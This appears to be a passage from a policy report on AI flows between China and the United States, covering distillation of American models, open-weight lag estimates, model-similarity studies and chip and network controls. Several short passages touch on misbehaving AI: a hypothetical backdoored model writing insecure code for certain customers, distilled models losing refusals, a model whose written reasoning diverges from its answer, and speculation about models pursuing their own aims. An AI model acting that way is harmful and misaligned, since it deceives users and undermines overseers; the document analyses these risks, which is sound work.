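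In the foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare these models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. They recall that another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, and nobody can see it the way they can see equipment on a phone mast.

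The committees are right that models are hard to trace, as the Composer 2 case shows, but the comparison with network equipment exaggerates how dependent the companies are. Network equipment needs regular updates from its maker, whereas the copies of Chinese models in America would continue to work even if every Chinese developer stopped releasing models. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash estimated that one model, which is part of a larger system, would take six months to replace, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

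A more serious worry is that a model may have been trained to misbehave in ways that ordinary tests miss. A developer could, for example, train it to write less secure code for certain customers. The model would need no connection to China to do this, and fine-tuning might not remove the behaviour. This would be a dangerous form of influence but a poor means of control, because the developer would have to decide what the model should do before releasing it and couldn't change those instructions afterwards.

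The Chinese military records that the committees examined are better evidence about control. A July 2026 tender for a cyber training facility of the People's Liberation Army required DeepSeek's models. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. The committees say that major American companies use some of the same model families. A Chinese cyber unit and an American delivery company may therefore be running closely related models for unrelated purposes.

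The chairmen made twelve recommendations. They want the United States to start a national programme for open-weight models, test Chinese models systematically, and bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and their origins. Such lists would provide much of the information about cross-border use that download counts lack.

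Chinese industry experts told Global Times that the inquiry was politically driven (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The chairmen certainly had a political purpose, and three companies are too few to generalize from. But the facts about those companies come from the companies' own documents and briefings, so they are more reliable than the chairmen's forecast.

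### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, can carry skill across a border without anyone publishing anything. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well this works by training smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on answers from its R1 model and publishing the results. The Llama versions were American models trained on a Chinese model's answers, so they are hard to place in a table of models by country.

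The dispute is about distillation without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a laboratory there would need an intermediary or a false identity to use them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the White House's top science official said that Moonshot may have operated a covert platform for large-scale distillation of American models. In November, the House chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

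DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of this charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers said they had not deliberately trained the underlying model on answers from OpenAI's models. They added that the web pages they had collected contained many such answers, so the model could have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, since people post chatbots' answers all over the web, and it means some knowledge would pass between models even if everyone obeyed the rules.

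American companies can see the accounts, the payments and the questions, so they are well placed to know that somebody used thousands of false accounts, but they can't see what the customers did with the answers. Some customers may have used the answers to test their own models, which also takes many questions, though that would hardly explain millions of exchanges through false accounts. So large-scale distillation probably took place.

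To find out how much the American answers helped, someone would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. No one has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. The House report has a classified annex, so the government may have better evidence, but the public can't check whether "much" is accurate.

Distilled copies may also lack the original model's safeguards, a concern the chairmen raised in their first announcement, according to MeriTalk. A student model may be trained on a teacher's answers about chemistry without any examples of the questions the teacher would refuse. A model's skills can therefore spread more widely than the restrictions its developers put on them.

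### How far behind

If models and answers cross borders so easily, developers elsewhere should never be far behind the leader. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag on a single scale of general ability. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so the figure depends partly on the date of measurement. Several earlier open flagship models were also roughly two to six months behind at release, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

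Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the details of its cybersecurity figure. The British government's AI Security Institute describes its own similar tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* combined results from 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private.

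| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

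The difference between results on public and private questions suggests that the shortest lags understate the real gap. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, or tune their models for that style of test. A lag of three months is probably about right for the popular tests but too low for unfamiliar work.

These lags are also between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon doesn't have to get ideas across a border. The owners of the best American models choose not to publish them, and Chinese laboratories may have unpublished models too. So the lag depends on what companies are willing to release as well as on what they can build.

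### Copying or parallel invention

In the earlier model of two racing blocs, the gap is small either if the follower copies quickly or if its own work is nearly as productive as the leader's, so a short lag does not prove copying.

The Soviet nuclear program included both a copied design and one developed largely independently. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the American one, having copied the design with the help of spies. It tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the American one, but its physicists seem to have worked out most of that design themselves. Someone who knew only the dates might guess that the hydrogen bomb was the copy, because it followed the American one sooner.

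AI developers are even better placed to invent the same things separately, because they read the same papers, train on much of the same public text and use similar chips. When one company releases a model with a new ability, the others learn that the ability is possible and where to spend their effort. This is also a flow of ideas, but it conveys much less information than a million copied answers.

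Some evidence points to independent work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 debuted at the top of a ranking in which developers compare models' website code without knowing which model wrote it. Moonshot could not have got that lead just by imitating models that did worse. In September 2026, an American developer reported that GLM-5.3, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, the American developer of Mythos Preview had judged it too dangerous for general release. Outsiders could hardly have collected millions of answers from a model they couldn't buy. Zhipu may have learned from other American models that were on sale, but it must have closed at least part of the gap by itself.

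Other evidence points to copying, including the false accounts. The longer lag in cybersecurity could also be a result of distillation, since closed models refuse many questions about hacking, but it could equally mean that Chinese developers put more effort into other subjects. A better test would be to block a large group of suspicious accounts at American companies and check whether the Chinese models released over the following months fall further behind, as they should if distillation matters a lot. So far the measurements don't show a clear pattern. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate of the cybersecurity lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

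Chinese developers have probably learned from American models, with and without permission, and are also good enough to have stayed fairly close in capability without some of that help. Similarities between the models' outputs might help to distinguish what they learned from American models from what they achieved independently, though models that learned from the same web pages would also resemble each other.

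### What moves each way

In 2023 and 2024, model weights mostly went from Europe and the United States to the rest of the world, and Chinese researchers built on Llama. Now many go from China to the United States, where developers use whole models that Chinese companies chose to release. Chinese developers, in turn, use answers from American models rather than the models themselves, mostly against the wishes of the American companies. Some American companies also sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories, and the House chairmen want the government to look into these sales.

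This could change if Chinese developers publish less, and there are some signs of that. The House chairmen say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised output prices on its own service by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. That doesn't make the weights less open, since other companies can run the same model and charge less. In November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model so far. Overall, the terms are getting stricter, but the leading Chinese companies are still releasing very good models.

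The Chinese government has reasons both to allow and to ban open releases of AI models. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which a ban would damage. But each release gives rivals, including the American military, a free copy of China's work. Mozilla reports that Washington, facing a similar choice from the other side, debated a ban of its own in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

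If either government stopped the flow, American companies could keep the models they had, but those models would slowly become outdated. The House report said the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. Amazon published Ergo eleven days after the report came out. On Raschka's scale, a company that had to replace the best Chinese open-weight model with Ergo in early December would have lost about three months of progress.

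## Whether systems that think alike count as one

Suppose American and Chinese developers kept learning from each other's models for years, until their systems had much the same knowledge and gave much the same answers. The systems would still have separate owners. Today's models are already alike in many ways, though they differ sharply on a few subjects.

### Similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 requests that have many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model. A program scored how close any two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. The average score for a pair of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their advertisements for a phone case shared whole phrases.

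These scores are weaker evidence of likeness than they seem. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with pairs of answers to different requests, which score 0.1 to 0.2, and any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some likeness remained, but neither study measured how alike people's answers would be.

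*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with volunteers' answers to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Similarity averaged 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque, perhaps because the weaker models often write nonsense in it. The result held between all five families of models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

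*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers instead of using similarity scores. When asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95 per cent of the time, and when asked for any word at all, they said "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The paper also compared the models with American students from around 2004 in 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Countries were an exception. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others, with only two of 820 naming the United States. Models from Chinese laboratories were about as conventional as those from the leading American ones.

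If two blocs relied on current language models, frequent agreement between them in the free-choice test suggested by the split-brain research would therefore be almost no evidence of shared control.

### Shared mistakes

Two models that both answer correctly will agree, so shared wrong answers are better evidence that they think alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on harder questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies.

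However, some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so unrelated models could give the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) allowed for this, and most of the excess agreement on the first set of questions disappeared. Some remained on the harder set, where it seemed to depend on who had developed the models.

Jo and colleagues noted a limitation of their own method, which uses the models' results to estimate how tempting an answer is. If every model made the same mistake, the method would simply class the question as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. The similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models.

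Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used people to estimate difficulty instead. Nine models from seven American, Chinese and French developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had already judged each pair. A model made an error when it disagreed with the majority of people. Kohli then worked out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

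n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The nine models had an r of 0.391, so n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The panel was also much less accurate than nine independent judges would have been, and item difficulty explained less than a seventh of the shortfall.

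By the same formula, a minister who consults an American, a Chinese and a French model gets the equivalent of about 1.7 independent opinions. Choosing models from different families helps a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families, based on judgements read from the models' internal activity.

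### Where the likeness comes from

Two models can be alike even if neither learned from the other. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a version of Llama trained only to predict text and trained it further on about a thousand examples, including metaphors about subjects other than time. The model then favoured particular images, such as a river for time, that appeared in none of the example metaphors. When they added an example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still preferred the river. It used the sandwich only after they had repeated the example several times.

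Fortier and colleagues conclude that models acquire these preferences from their initial training text, and that later training brings them out. Developers who use much the same text can therefore independently produce models with the same clichés. This is becoming harder to distinguish from copying, though, because newer collections of web text include many chatbot answers.

An earlier, more ambitious explanation is the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As summarised in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the idea is that as models improve, the internal maps on which "shoe" lies near "boot" become more alike, because they all represent the same world. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the size and depth of models inflate the usual similarity scores. Correcting for this removed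 most of the evidence that whole maps converge, though models still tended to agree on which things are close neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that the correction may have hidden a wider resemblance, so whether whole maps converge is still an open question.

### Where models differ

The clearest differences between Chinese and Western models concern Chinese politics. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an audit of DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12 produced an error or an empty reply, but the audit found substantial censorship in other answers, and the model's written reasoning often didn't match its final answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found refusals and evasive answers in a test about Taiwan.

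Some of a model's political slant is in its weights, so it crosses the border with the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified internal features linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. An American company that downloads such a model also gets these features, and has to find them before it can remove them.

However, models don't divide neatly into two camps. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often nineteen models complied with requests involving political claims, including criticisms of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. For ten of the models, compliance rates for those criticisms and for other political claims differed by less than ten percentage points. Censorship partly explained the low compliance of models from two Chinese laboratories. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, complied more often with requests critical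 of China (83 per cent) than with harmless ones (70 per cent).

The models are surprisingly alike on broader values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two questionnaires about morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American models, then compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, changed the answers only slightly. A questionnaire may not predict what a model does in practice, but so far these results don't fit Dreyer's expectation that different political orders will produce very different AI.

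The political differences between Chinese and American models are narrow, but they are better evidence about control than the similarities are. The models can agree about oaks without anyone coordinating them. They disagree about Tiananmen Square because Chinese law restricts what a model may say about it, and American developers answer to a different government.

### Twins, libraries and chess programs

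Two systems can have the same contents even if nothing that happens to one affects the other. One can also affect the other without both being under common control.

Identical twins raised apart have nearly the same genes, so if one develops a hereditary disease, a doctor has good reason to test the other. But they are still two people. When one learns Portuguese, the other doesn't, and if they grow up in hostile countries, they may fight on opposite sides of a war. Their likeness comes from a common origin and gives neither any control over the other.

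Two libraries with the same books can count as one or two, depending on the purpose. Someone who had read everything in one would learn nothing new from the other, so as sources of information they amount to one library. An insurer would count two, because a fire in one would leave the other standing. Wells wanted copies of his encyclopaedia on several continents for the same kind of protection. The comparison is limited, though, because libraries have no aims and so can't come into conflict.

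Two copies of a chess program can think alike and still have opposing goals. When they play each other, their contents are identical, and every move by one affects what the other does next. Each could compute exactly how the other would reply in any position. Yet one selects moves to checkmate White and the other to checkmate Black, only because they were assigned different sides.

Something similar happens with language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes markets in which ten copies of one model forecast the answers to 50 questions. When all ten forecast honestly, their errors coincided so often that together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. When the experimenters changed only the instructions, telling some copies to bet against the truth, the errors of honest and dishonest copies had a correlation of −0.33,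 so one group tended to be wrong where the other was right.

The best argument for counting similar systems as one is that they make the same mistakes and an observer can predict them together. A question that fools one model has a good chance of fooling the others. A hospital's backup model may fail on the same patients as its main one. Similar models may also be unable to behave differently when they have a reason to. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues with games that sometimes rewarded players for choosing differently from one another. People then did so, but the language models' choices stayed as similar as before.

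The best argument against counting similar systems as one is that they can still fight, even when they have the same aim. Francis I of France supposedly said that he and his rival Charles V were in perfect agreement, since they both wanted Milan. Similarly, two copies of a model with the instruction "protect your owner's country" could attack each other if their owners had different countries.

It makes sense to treat very similar systems as one when planning for accidents. But whether a global brain would be a single intelligence depends mainly on common control, which similarity doesn't provide. This could change if models developed aims of their own that overrode their owners' instructions. If those aims also concerned the world as a whole rather than each copy's own side, separately owned systems might work toward the same ends without communicating. The studies of similarity measured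 models' answers, not their aims, so they are no evidence that this is happening.

### What likeness costs

Similar systems make fewer independent attempts at a problem. Suppose each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of nine independent attempts succeeds is about 87 per cent, but if the nine are so alike that they amount to two independent attempts, the chance is only 36 per cent.

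*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on some open-ended problems in mathematics and coding. These shared failures were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as one would expect from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help with a problem that they all get wrong.

Thinking alike can also stop people from discovering that they are wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) simulated 1,000 people who chose in turn between two options, each taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option did badly early on by chance, everyone abandoned it, so nobody learned how good it was. Society identified the better option more often when people were split into groups that saw only their own results, much as partly separated groups did better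 in the remedy game.

Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless think critics exaggerate the harm. A few people who experiment are often enough to correct such a mistake, and in their simulations of hiring, a single system that pooled information from many different ones did at least as well as the separate systems. But someone has to build the different systems first. Two blocs with nearly identical models could still go to war, but they would lose much of the variety that Diamond credited to a divided Europe.

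Users can recover some variety by asking for it. Among the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could classify, asking for startling or unusual metaphors cut the most common idea's share from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But different models may give the same unusual answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were "durian" and another 34 per cent were "rambutan".

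## What separation would require

American and Chinese models give similar answers largely because their developers start from the same web text, papers and code. For the two systems to develop separately, somebody would have to cut off these shared sources and replace whatever a bloc couldn't do without. This would have to happen at every layer of the AI technology stack, from undersea cables and chips to data and finished models.

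A September 2026 commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, predicts that hardware will split, because governments can count chips and stop them at a border. It expects models to keep spreading, because nobody can recall published weights and distillation is very hard to detect. The world would then pay for two chip industries and two sets of standards, and neither side would get the security it wanted.

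Model weights are likely to be harder to contain than chips, because a single copy is enough. A laboratory that smuggles in a tenth of the chips it wants is still short of the other nine-tenths, but if one in ten of its attempts to get a model's weights succeeds, it has the whole model. Leaks also become more likely as more people hold the weights. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance that they stay secret for the year is 95 per cent with five holders, 37 per cent with 100 and close to zero with 1,000.

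But a model that only five people can copy may be easier to contain than a chip that hundreds of dealers sell, so the thesis is most convincing for models that are already public.

### Cables and routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each of which sends neighbouring networks a list of the addresses it can reach. When a cable breaks, traffic takes another route if there is one. Tonga had only one international cable in January 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke it and left the country almost offline for five weeks. Several cables between Europe and Asia broke in the Red Sea in 2024, but other cables still worked, so the damage mostly slowed traffic.

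Outsiders would therefore find it very hard to disconnect a large country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two of the biggest American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russian customers, but Russians stayed online through other carriers. Ukraine asked ICANN, which coordinates internet names, to revoke Russian domains such as .ru, and ICANN refused. A government that controls the gateways on its own territory could disconnect the country much more easily.

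The United States has mostly tried to influence where cables land and who builds them. In 2020 Google and Facebook gave up plans to connect a new Pacific cable to Hong Kong after American officials objected, and used it to reach Taiwan and the Philippines instead. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, say in a declaration reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* that they want only "trusted" cables and data centres, outside the control of countries of concern. Such rules may reduce spying, but a file from California can still reach Hong Kong through Tokyo.

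A slow connection wouldn't keep models out either. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take about two and a half days to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

### Four national networks

Three state-owned companies run nearly all of China's links to foreign networks. Filters on those links block banned addresses, return false results when a computer looks up a banned site, and break off suspicious connections. They keep most of the public off Google, Facebook and X. A virtual private network can get around them, but many people don't bother. When the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools to bypass the filters, about half never used them, and almost none of the others read foreign news until the experimenters encouraged them to.

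Chinese AI researchers do bother to get around the firewall. Every researcher White spoke to in Chinese laboratories in April 2026 read X daily to follow American work, and they used Hugging Face to find models, data and test results. The firewall affects what most Chinese people know about politics far more than what Chinese engineers know about AI.

Russia passed a law in 2019 that requires internet providers to install filters under state control and provides for a national copy of the internet's address directory. Officials announced successful disconnection tests that year and in 2021, but gave little evidence that outsiders could check. In December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services for about a day. Before the law, in 2018, Russia's communications regulator tried to stop the messaging service Telegram by blocking millions of addresses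 belonging to Amazon and Google. This disrupted unrelated businesses, but Telegram continued to work, and the regulator lifted the ban two years later.

Iran has built a national network so that domestic banks and government services can keep running when it cuts foreign links. It cut them for about a week during protests in November 2019, when traffic fell to around 5 per cent of its normal level, and again during the war with Israel in June 2025. The research firm Top10VPN estimated that the 2019 shutdown cost about $60 million a day. The figure is rough because such estimates mostly multiply the length of a shutdown by the share of the economy that depends on the internet.

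North Korea is the most closed country. Most people there who can go online can use only a domestic network with state-chosen content. A small, trusted group can use the internet, and some of its members are highly skilled at using it. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

| Country | What it kept out | What still got through | Cost |
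|---|---|---|---|
| China | Google, many news sites and most foreign social media, for most people | Papers, code and models, and more through private networks | No agreed estimate |
| Russia | Selected sites, and many foreign services during regional tests | Most foreign traffic the rest of the time | Disruption to unrelated businesses, with no agreed total |
| Iran | Nearly all foreign traffic during shutdowns | Connections through smuggled satellite terminals | Roughly $60 million a day in 2019 |
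| North Korea | Nearly everything, for nearly everyone | Whatever a small trusted group chose to look up | Impossible to separate from the other costs of isolation |

All four governments allowed access for people they needed. A few thousand people with good connections are probably enough to keep a country's laboratories up to date, so a government can isolate its population without isolating its science.

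### Chips and the machines that make them

A technology is easiest to cut off when only one supplier can make it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It has never delivered one to China, because the Dutch government withholds the export licence. But ASML's engineers can change jobs, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

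Finished chips are much harder to control, and American policy has changed direction several times. The government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited sales to most of the world, but it rescinded the rule that May (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In January 2026 it loosened the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case.

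Meanwhile, buyers found ways around the rules. For about a year, a Chinese company could in principle have a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia buy the chips, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. Guidance in May 2026 extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was, but companies could still rent chips abroad. White reports that several Chinese laboratories did meaningful parts of their training on machines in Singapore and elsewhere and regarded this as ordinary planning rather than evasion.

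In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against remote access of this kind. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply chips for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that since 2024 American investigators have also been looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry into suspected diversion to China.

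The controls first depended on where a chip was going, then also on who owned the buyer, and now also on who uses the chip remotely. Customs officers can check shipments, but checking those users requires finding out who is behind each account at a foreign data centre. AI companies have much the same problem with distillation. Hardware is therefore harder to divide than the Caixin thesis implies.

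China is also replacing what it can't buy. According to White, Zhipu trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. But he also says that Zhipu's chips, like those of most Chinese developers, were about 80 per cent Nvidia and 20 per cent Huawei, and that the Huawei chips mainly ran finished models. Training a large model without Nvidia chips is evidently possible, but it was still unusual in April 2026.

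White concludes that the controls have failed, because they pushed Chinese engineers to design more efficient models and created demand for Chinese chips. Both effects are plausible, but nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy as many chips as they wanted.

In the earlier model of two racing blocs, the controls might slow China down without leaving it far behind, because taking chips away mainly reduces *b*, what the follower achieves by its own work. With a = 12, b = 6 and f = 2, the follower settles three months behind. If *b* falls to 3, the lag grows only to four and a half months. If *b* stays at 6 and the copying rate, *f*, falls to 0.1, the lag grows to five years. Losing chips would also slow copying somewhat, since a laboratory needs them to train a model on the ideas it copies. But as long as copying is fast, a bloc can lose half of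 its own productivity and stay fairly close.

### Two coalitions

The United States can't cut off the supply of chips by itself, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make essential parts of them or the machines that produce them. This is one reason for Pax Silica. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American think tank, lists seven countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch in December 2025, including Britain, Japan and Singapore. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate, looser AI Opportunity Statement.

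The declaration covers minerals, energy, chips, networks and AI models, but it is not binding. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members get access to shared investment opportunities and are supposed to move towards coordinated export controls. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that membership carried no licensing requirements.

China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is based in Shanghai, and its stated aims are international cooperation and global governance of AI. It is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). All the founders are developing countries or countries that China groups with them, such as Russia. *Xi offers AI olive branch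 to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as offering developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and giving 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings.

A country could reasonably want American chips and Chinese training. Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, joined the first on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), and signed up to the second three weeks later. In August, Reuters reported on an American draft letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they couldn't join both. The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to The Business Times' *‘Can’t have it both ways’* (2026).

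The Caixin commentary treats Singapore as the clearest victim, saying that American officials assured it in May that it would not have to choose, then sent it the letter by August. Public sources don't confirm that the letter was sent. Reuters had an undated draft and couldn't find out when officials meant to send it, and Singapore's own statements don't mention a letter. In January, MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry, had described Singapore's part in Pax Silica as ordinary cooperation for mutual benefit. In September, MDDI (2026) told parliament that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and was considering it. The minister added that one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives were not very meaningful, and that Singapore has regular talks on digital matters with both powers.

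November's chip rule makes the two camps look even less like blocs. Because of the risk of diversion, it also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting. The first three countries are founding members of WAICO, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but the United States evidently did not consider its signature enough of a guarantee.

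### Programming tools

A chip is of little use without software to run a neural network's calculations on it. Nvidia has offered CUDA, a set of programming tools for its chips, since 2007, and its engineers and customers have spent two decades making it fast and reliable. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. To catch up, Huawei needs thousands of small, highly tuned programs for individual operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. White reports that the company pays top undergraduates up to 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400, for each one.

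CUDA would separate along with the chips because it is designed for Nvidia's hardware. The software layer above it is harder to divide. Huawei is adding support for its Ascend chips to PyTorch, which lets an engineer write a model in PyTorch and run it on either company's chips with fewer changes. Zhipu's engineers spend a month before each release making sure two widely used open-source programs run the new model well. Two kinds of chip can therefore support one shared body of software, much as the Caixin author expects.

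A split could still happen gradually, without a government order. White, whose job is to promote open-source projects, says Chinese laboratories reliably contribute fixes to shared software but often keep new features in their own versions. If those versions diverge enough, engineers on each side will find the other's code harder to use, even though they can still read it.

### Text, papers and people

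According to White, nearly all leading Chinese models train mostly on English text. Developers compare models with tests that are mostly in English, so a model that is weak in English looks weak overall. Much of the English text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. An American law could stop new downloads, at least officially, but Chinese laboratories would keep everything they had already copied.

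China could rely less on English by choosing different training data. DeepSeek trained its V4 model on more Chinese text than most of its competitors use, and White says Chinese words sometimes appear in the model's reasoning before it answers in English. A bloc that went much further would lose a large part of what people have written about science and programming. Its models would have less in common with foreign ones, but would probably be worse for several years.

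A government could stop papers more easily at the source than at the border. It can forbid its own researchers to publish, but to keep foreign papers out, it would have to watch everyone who can receive an email. The scientific separations of the twentieth century show the harm this can do, and researchers then didn't have a worldwide network that delivered papers on the day their authors posted them.

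Governments can stop people from leaving, and China has done so. When its planning agency ordered Meta to give up Manus in April 2026, the authorities also barred some Manus executives from leaving the country. By then Manus engineers had already joined Meta's AI team. Even if Meta returns the company, its employees will keep what they learned from those engineers. The agency also told several leading AI companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it.

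White describes these measures as building two separate AI ecosystems, but says they made no difference to his conversations with engineers. Both can be true, because investment and jobs usually need somebody's approval, while an engineer can explain an idea in conversation without it.

### Weights and answers

Beijing could stop most new Chinese models from leaving by instructing a handful of companies. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the weights of their models. The Caixin author is right that nobody can recall a published model, but a ban could still keep later models from leaving, and the copies already abroad would become more outdated each month.

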